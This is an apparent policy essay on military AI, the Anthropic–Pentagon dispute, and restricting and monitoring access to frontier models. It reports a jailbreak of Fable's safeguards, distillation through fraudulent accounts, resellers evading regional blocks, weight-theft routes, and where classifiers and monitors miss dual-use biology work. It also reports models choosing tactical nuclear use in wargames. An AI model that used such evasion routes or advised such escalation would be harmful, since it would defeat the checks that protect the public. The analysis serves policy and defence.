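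The war in Ukraine shows why armies want autonomy. In a 2025 CSIS report, Kateryna Bondar found that software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Jamming often cuts the radio link to the pilot, but a drone with this software can finish the attack without it. In most of these drones, a person still picks the target. But jamming also prevents a person from supervising the weapon, so there is strong pressure to automate the choice of target too. Far less public evidence exists on how often fully autonomous weapons hit the wrong target, because armies seldom publish such records.

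### Software that recommends targets

Other systems suggest targets and leave the decision to a person, who may approve whatever the software suggests. In April 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on a target, although the army's own checks had found the system wrong about 10% of the time. If both figures were right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examine each target independently. No outside investigator has examined the system.

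Experiments provide better-controlled evidence of deference. In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers to decide whether a simulated drone should fire at a target, then had a machine agree or disagree at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers changed their minds in about two thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The volunteers were mostly students and members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Trained officers may defer less, though they also work under more pressure.

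Software that lowers the error rate in targeting can still increase the number of mistaken strikes if it lets analysts approve many more targets. Suppose analysts approve 50 targets a week and get 6% of them wrong, making three mistakes. If software cuts the error rate to 2% but lets them approve 1,000 targets a week, they make 20 mistakes, and the campaign becomes more dangerous for bystanders even though each strike is safer. Whether any of these mistakes is unlawful depends largely on whether commanders took feasible precautions, and a 20-second check of a target would be hard to defend as such a precaution.

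### AI advice in a nuclear crisis

No government is known to have given an AI system the power to launch nuclear weapons. A more likely danger is that leaders or their staff will ask AI what an enemy intends and how to respond, and will escalate because of its advice.

*AI Arms and Influence*, a February 2026 paper by Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested how AI models handle such crises. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in those with a deadline.

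We can't infer the likelihood of nuclear war from these results. The models had information only about a fictional world, their choices had no real consequences, and the design of the game may have rewarded aggression. There were also only 21 games, and no humans played them for comparison. An earlier wargame by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. Neither study shows what a president would do with a model's advice, since a president also hears from generals, diplomats and allies.

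The deadline's effect is the most useful finding for policy, because real crises tend to leave little time for decisions. A ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in scenarios without a deadline would have concluded that its advice was cautious.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a supplier can limit what a government does. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, for work that could include foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

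In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Neither use is always unlawful, so Anthropic was asking for more than a promise to obey the law.

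On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even outside defence. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

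The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also found that the company did not fit the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called the company hostile. Two days after the date on the memorandum, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, because the company has no access to the models once the Pentagon has installed them.

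In the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way. On 25 September it upheld the company's exclusion under a broader 2018 law, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops performing a function, whatever their motive. Anthropic has no off switch for Claude, but it shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not the open enforcement of a contract, and that any replacement supplier would now face the same threat.

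The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). The California ruling against the first designation and the wider boycott still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the second case, which was still ongoing in mid-November according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

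Whoever wins in court, supplier terms are hard to verify. Judge Lin's order describes Anthropic's restrictions as purely contractual, since the company could neither enforce them technically nor see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could only ask. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Michael nevertheless cited an executive's questions about a military operation as one of the reasons for the designation, which will discourage other suppliers from asking.

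A company could instead train its model to refuse certain tasks, which would work even where the company can't see how the model is used. But the D.C. majority treated that kind of control over the product as a security risk. A government can also buy from another company. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement allows all lawful purposes and rules out independent control of autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already requires human control. It said it would also run its own safeguards, which gives it more influence than a contract alone. It added that the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood at the time, so the Pentagon would have to follow them even if it later changed its policy.

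### Should suppliers or elected officials decide?

The government has a serious argument that elected authorities should make these decisions. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off a programme's money, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. Commanders also need to know in advance that their software will work. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. Such a call would be useless when missiles are a few minutes away. If every supplier set its own ethical limits, an operation that relied on products from ten companies might have to comply with ten sets of limits.

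Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier that accepts government work but keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it is free to do and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with. But they do not justify a ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and military contractors, because that ban would not have protected any military system. The argument for deferring to elected authorities is also weaker where they have not decided the question. Congress has passed no general law on when a weapon may choose its own human targets. Without one, "all lawful uses" leaves much of the judgment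 to the executive's lawyers, who often work in secret. A statute would have the democratic authority that a company's terms lack, and it would apply no matter which model the Pentagon bought.

### The Pentagon's own rule

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the setting. It does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often assume it does. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release a drone that then finds its own targets.

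Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems, such as supervised defences against sudden missile attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Software that only recommends targets needs no such approval, because a person formally chooses the target. The Lavender reports and Holbrook's experiment suggest that this is a significant gap.

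The 2023 version was in force when the dispute with Anthropic began, and OpenAI's agreement cites it. But it is a department policy, so a secretary can weaken or withdraw it without a vote in Congress. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 pointed towards fewer restrictions. In a passage that contrasted "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts.

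Congress is the best-placed outside check on the directive. It has required the Pentagon to report any changes to the directive, and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and the reviews it has waived. Members can question officials about classified programmes, but they depend on the department for the facts, most of which the public cannot see. The department also has fewer independent specialists to check whether a system behaves as its developers promised, because in May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees weapons testing from 94 people to about 45.

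### The UN talks and the REAIM summits

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has drafted possible rules, and supporters hoped that the treaty's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November 2026, would use the draft to start negotiations on a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour halfway through the conference. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to act at once to preserve human control over the use of force.

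The conference did not open those negotiations. The experts will continue drafting the text until 2028 and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block a proposal even if it has 98 supporters.

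The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. A treaty without them might still discourage sales and make autonomous attacks on people less respectable. But countries can leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty, mainly because of the danger from Russia.

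Limits on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than limits on landmines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that needs human approval to attack may look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove that requirement. Investigators might learn more after an attack, from a recovered drone or from records of who gave which order. A treaty could require armies to keep such records, though few would show them to a rival in wartime.

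The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced broader but weaker promises. Governments endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023 and a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. The Seoul text supports human control over the use of nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on matters such as human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States and China did not sign, although the United States had backed both earlier texts. None of the three texts is legally binding or provides for inspectors, so each government judges its own compliance.

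A promise that nobody can verify may still hold if breaking it would endanger the government that made it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command system, but neither leader has much reason to hand that decision to a machine. The agreement does not cover the use of AI to advise a leader before the decision, and in a crisis both sides may see an advantage in getting that advice faster. Autonomous drones offer an advantage every day of a war, so a similar promise about them would be much harder to keep.

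## Can restricting access keep dangerous capabilities from attackers?

Most attackers depend on AI that other people build, so the companies that build it can deny them the best models. This works well against people who have no technical skill, credentials or connections, but badly against states and insiders who already have approved access.

### Ways to restrict a model

If a developer keeps a model to itself, attackers cannot use it unless they steal it, but defenders cannot use it either. Anthropic chose a middle course in April 2026, when it gave about 50 organisations a head start with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Amazon's cloud service offered the model only to organisations on an approved list, starting with companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research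 Preview)* (2026). In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only trusted partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about hacking or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions, by Anthropic's count.

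The weakness of this design is that the public version has the same dangerous abilities as the restricted one. Anyone who finds a good enough jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, can use them without an identity check. Anthropic accepts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it probably cannot make any model immune to jailbreaks, so it set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers should then get answers only to those requests, but the classifiers also block harmless requests from everyone else.

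Some customers receive a model's results but cannot give it instructions. Since August 2026, a product called Claude Security has used Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code and list flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is riskier because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. The argument is sound, although an attacker who obtained a list of unrepaired flaws could also use it.

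Companies also refuse service by region. Anthropic tries to block users in countries such as China, Russia and North Korea, and has started asking some customers for a government photo ID and a picture of themselves, according to Osawa in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*.

### What applicants must show

Security professionals often need the abilities that the public version blocks. For example, a company may hire testers to break into its systems and report how they did it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sorts such users into three tiers.

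| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What applicants must show | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Identity, a description of their security work, basic account security | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Also background checks, stricter account security and a record of such work | 75 |
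| Specialized Access | Organisations | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Also authority to test such systems and a reason why the second tier is not enough | 25 |

Individuals prove their identity with a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For the second tier, a small testing firm without industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the third tier. No tier permits extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data, and none loosens the safeguards on biology.

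The programme has opened up quickly. By November 2026, Anthropic offered its newest pair of models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and every tier included Mythos. Independent researchers can now apply to do defensive work with a model stronger than the one that only about 50 organisations could use in April. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Trusted Access. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, security skills and planned defensive work, and does not approve everyone. GPT-5.5 refused fewer requests from approved users, and a smaller group could use a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. IT Brief New Zealand reports that individuals in this group had to turn on extra account protection and that OpenAI still blocked requests that could support real-world harm.

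Access for biologists has been narrower. OpenAI rates its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, as able to help novices make known threats. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers a less restricted service only to select institutions that already have a contract with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. Anthropic at first kept professional biologists on its weaker Opus models while it developed an access programme with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply for the stronger model through a separate verification programme.

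### What a check cannot establish

A passport check shows who applied, and a business register shows that the applicant's employer exists, but neither reveals what the applicant intends. The ban on requests with "stated malicious intent" stops only applicants who disclose that intent. A criminal with experience in computer security can describe the same work and supply the same certificates as an honest tester, and may need the same tools.

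The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any test of identity, employer or scientific purpose. The scientists whose worrying research Anthropic described in September 2026 may also have had impeccable credentials.

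Checks also go out of date. An approved tester may lose their job, fall into debt or start working for someone else, and an approved firm may hire someone the developer has never vetted. Anthropic requires background checks in the upper two tiers, but the applicant's organisation carries them out and attests that it has done so.

Even if every approved user stays honest, someone else may take over an account. Companies can limit this risk more easily than they can judge a user's intent. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace their access keys (the codes that let a program use the model) at least every seven days, so a thief can use a stolen key for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer allow these long-lived keys for Defense Access. A thief who controls an approved user's computer may still be able to use the model as that person.

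### Resellers, false accounts and an unconfirmed breach

Regional blocks have failed on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might also produce, so checking accounts one at a time could easily miss the campaign.

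Other customers buy access from a middleman. One tenant of a Beijing office building said that six of the building's roughly 30 businesses sold access to Claude, according to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Large firms have reportedly gained access through overseas entities and cloud services, and *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) names Ant Group and ByteDance among them.

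Most of these customers probably want help with programming or research. But a criminal can use the same resellers, and the developer then sees the reseller's account instead of the criminal's. Some of the weapons developers Anthropic caught using Claude in 2026 were in Russia and China, so the regional block had not stopped them.

Those accounts gave access to ordinary models, but the reported breach of Mythos Preview is more worrying because Anthropic had limited that model to chosen partners. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly kept using the model but did not attack anyone with it. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that Bloomberg's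 source provided screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating the report but did not confirm the access. It also said it had no sign that its own systems were affected or that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment.

David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". Even a small risk per person adds up across that many people. Suppose each approved person has a one in 10,000 chance each year of leaking access or losing control of an account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then about 39% with 5,000 people and over 99% with 50,000. Lindner also guessed that if a random forum could get in, China already had.

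A leaked account is much less serious than a leaked model, because the developer can close the account once it notices the leak, and the safeguards that apply to that account still work until then.

### Theft of the model itself

Someone who steals a model's weights controls the model as fully as a user of an open-weight model does. None of the checks described so far restrict the thief or anyone who receives a copy.

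In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. Since then the most cautious developers have kept their strongest models closed. Approved users of Mythos, unlike those of LLaMA, never receive the weights.

The weights remain a target for hackers and for employees with access. A developer can give fewer people access, require two people to approve any copying, and encrypt the files. It can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, which works because the files are so large. If a model's weights took up two terabytes, a thief limited to 10 megabytes a second would need a little over two days to copy them. At 100 kilobytes a second, the theft would take about 230 days, giving the developer far longer to notice.

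These measures are much more likely to stop a criminal group than a major intelligence service. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. They judged that no developer could yet withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its standard explicitly did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

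Developers have since had reason to improve their security, but they also make ordinary mistakes. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code in March 2026 because of a packaging error. A company may well guard its model weights more carefully than this code. The public might not learn of a successful theft, since neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it.

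### The US government's suspension of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government briefly applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no help beyond what other models already offered, and the suspension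 did little to reduce the danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

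While the order was in force, some early partners, including the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The nationality rule therefore excluded an allied public agency devoted to defence, but would not have barred an American criminal.

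The episode shows that a government can withdraw a closed model within hours, which would be valuable if a model gave attackers serious new help. It also shows that this power is blunt without agreed criteria. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score each jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many harmful tasks it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would have scored low on added ability. Such a public standard would let officials act quickly on serious cases and give courts a basis for reviewing their decisions.

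The suspension also had a downside abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that a Chinese developer used it to argue that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". This is a reasonable concern for a foreign hospital or power company choosing an AI supplier.

### Costs to the people left out

The burden of filters and approval programmes falls mainly on legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some life scientists. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because, it says, waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Launching sooner was better for most customers, but the filter blocked professional biology and drug development on Anthropic's best public model. Delaying a medicine also harms people, although nobody will attribute that harm to a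 safeguard.

Small organisations find it harder to qualify. A large bank can produce a security certificate, a named testing team and an annual report. A two-person firm founded six months ago cannot get Red Team Access as a testing business without an accreditation or similar recognition, however skilled its staff are. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity, which again favours well-known organisations. Approved users must also pay for the model. Forrester concludes that approval and price together have widened the divide between rich and poor defenders.

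Access is also uneven between countries. The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from just over fifteen countries, and a hospital elsewhere may run the same software as a partner but lack the same means of checking it. Some benefits spread more widely, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic has also offered $35 million in credits to groups securing open-source software. But neither helps a poor country's tax office secure software that only it uses. Researchers in blocked regions also lack official access, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies their demand as one cause of the unofficial resale market.

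Restricting access gives AI companies a power that no legislature granted them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A security firm that loses access may lose customers to a rival that still has it. Anthropic, which sells its own security product, reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees a breach of its policies. Publishing the criteria for access, giving reasons for each refusal and allowing appeals to someone outside the company would reduce the risk of favouritism without admitting more attackers.

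Caution can also be good publicity, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". But Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and OpenAI restricts its own hacking models in much the same way. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, took the opposite view in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. A restriction can be both profitable and justified, so a commercial motive is weak evidence against it. It matters more whether outsiders such as AISI confirm that the model is as capable as the company says, and they did for Mythos Preview.

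### Which attackers it stops

Access control works best against a lone beginner with no affiliation. This person cannot pass the stricter checks, does not know an approved user and would struggle to develop a jailbreak.

Criminal groups are harder to stop because they steal identities and accounts for a living, but restricting access still raises their costs. None of the hackers in Anthropic's September 2026 cases used Mythos or Fable, which is mildly encouraging. However, Fable had been public for less than three of the nine months the cases cover, and the company cannot count attackers it failed to notice.

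An armed group probably falls between the two, depending on whether it can recruit someone with real credentials. A major state can set up convincing front companies, recruit an approved employee, try to steal the weights or build its own model. An insider already has access. To catch either a state or an insider, the developer has to rely on noticing suspicious behaviour after it has granted access.

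Better data would show how large these differences are. Companies could publish how many applicants they refuse, how many approved accounts they later ban, and how long honest applicants wait. With a company's consent, independent testers could apply under convincing false identities and report how many are approved.

The price of unofficial access would be another useful measure of whether a restriction works. If it does, resellers should have to charge well above the official price to cover the trouble and risk of evading it. *Real Money, Fake Models* describes resellers offering leading models at a discount, which suggests that ordinary regional blocks add little cost, although the paper also warns that some sellers misrepresent which model they supply. A high and rising price for genuine access to Mythos would be good evidence that the stricter checks do more.

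## Can monitoring detect misuse by people who already have access?

Monitoring can stop many obviously dangerous requests, and it sometimes exposes a project a user has tried to hide. It is much less reliable for research that could lead to either a medicine or a weapon, and nobody knows how much misuse it misses.

### From refusals to investigations

A developer first trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, using examples of good refusals and rewarding the answers that human or AI reviewers prefer. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an issue brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, warns that this changes the model's behavior without removing the dangerous information it learned, so some users can still extract it.

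Classifiers then check requests and answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that does this in two steps. First, a program called a probe, which uses very little compute, checks the numbers that the model computes while it answers. These numbers can reveal a harmful request even when the wording looks innocent. If the probe flags the exchange, a larger classifier checks the request and the answer together, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block the exchange.

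Users are told when Fable 5 hands a blocked request about biology or hacking to a weaker model. But Fortune (2026) reported that for some requests about developing frontier AI, Anthropic had made Fable's answers less effective without telling the user. The company decided to make this safeguard visible after critics objected. A secret safeguard is harder for attackers to work around, but if it flags an honest scientist by mistake, the scientist may rely on a bad answer.

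Refusals and classifiers can prevent harm because they act before the user receives an answer. The other layers mostly detect misuse that has already begun.

Some misuse is visible only in the pattern of an account's activity. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks these characters talked with at least 25,000 users. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions read like ordinary role-play and that no single conversation revealed the fraud. Software that compares requests over several days and across linked accounts is more likely to notice thousands of these characters. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging messages one by one, and uses both software and human reviewers.

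Human investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies, and shares them where relevant with governments, other investigators and the public.

A ban stops an account from getting more help, but the user keeps the earlier answers. Companies can prevent harm elsewhere by sharing what they find about misuse. The dating studio used other companies' models to suggest replies and edit pictures, so no single company could see the whole scheme. But if one company wrongly flags a scientist and shares that information, the scientist may lose access to several companies' models.

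### Why most alarms are false

Malicious conversations are so rare that even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100 million conversations are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 99 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in a thousand would be real. If each alarm involved a different person, banning everyone flagged would punish about a thousand innocent people for each guilty one.

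The company can do better by checking the history of each flagged account. A student who asks one odd question about a virus will usually have a history of homework questions, while someone developing a weapon may have asked related questions for weeks. Suppose this check clears 99% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real ones, and investigators spend half an hour on each alarm that remains.

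| | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Investigators' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 99 | About 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 hours |
| Detector and account history | 89 | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 545 hours |

If all these conversations took place in one day, the detector alone would create enough work for more than 6,000 investigators on eight-hour shifts. Adding the account check would reduce that to about 70.

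The account check also has drawbacks. It dismisses ten real cases that the detector had caught, and it helps little when an account is new or when a reseller's account mixes many customers' requests. Software has to examine the histories of about 100,000 innocent users. The company also has to store everyone's conversations for a time, because nobody knows in advance which accounts the detector will flag.

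Anthropic's classifiers show that a second check helps in practice, although they examine the conversation rather than the account's history. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to the United Nations University (UNU). In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the complete system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. The extra computing required also fell, from 23.7% to about 1%.

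Biologists can have many harmless requests refused even when the average rate of wrong refusals is low. If 1% of harmless requests were about biology and all the wrong refusals were among them, one in 20 harmless biology requests would be refused.

### Five biology cases from 2026

The best public evidence of how the layers work together comes from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. It describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biology that might also support a weapon. Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm.

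In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. In the proposed research, a military institute would try to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The company banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had evaded its regional blocks, and informed other AI companies and governments.

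Anthropic's detection was impressive, but the disruption did not last. The operator was back within days and adapted the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. The research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the activity in its report.

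Another researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are weaker and have looser safeguards. Anthropic judged that the models gave limited and mostly clerical help. The classifiers succeeded here, but that success depends on the less protected models staying weak.

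The classifiers let the other three projects through:

- A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application about orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The research aimed to understand how to weaken such a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.
- A researcher with state support used Claude to catalogue animal venoms and design new molecules from them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the work could also produce paralysing agents.
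- A researcher in a national programme redesigned toxins, mostly with medical aims, and told Claude to keep the description of some of them vague in progress reports.

In these three cases, Claude helped until Anthropic banned the accounts, though ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) stresses what the company stopped. Anthropic had built the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, and says they let the venom and toxin research through by design. It banned those two researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, not for their research, so a scientist doing the same work in a supported country might have kept access.

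Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, so the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. It adds that companies need to retain data to notice misuse. The cases strongly support the point about classifiers but are weaker evidence for trusted-user programmes, because several of these scientists might have passed an identity check. The main benefit of such a programme may be that the developer learns which laboratory is asking and can compare the laboratory's later requests with the project it declared.

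### A company as judge of foreign laboratories

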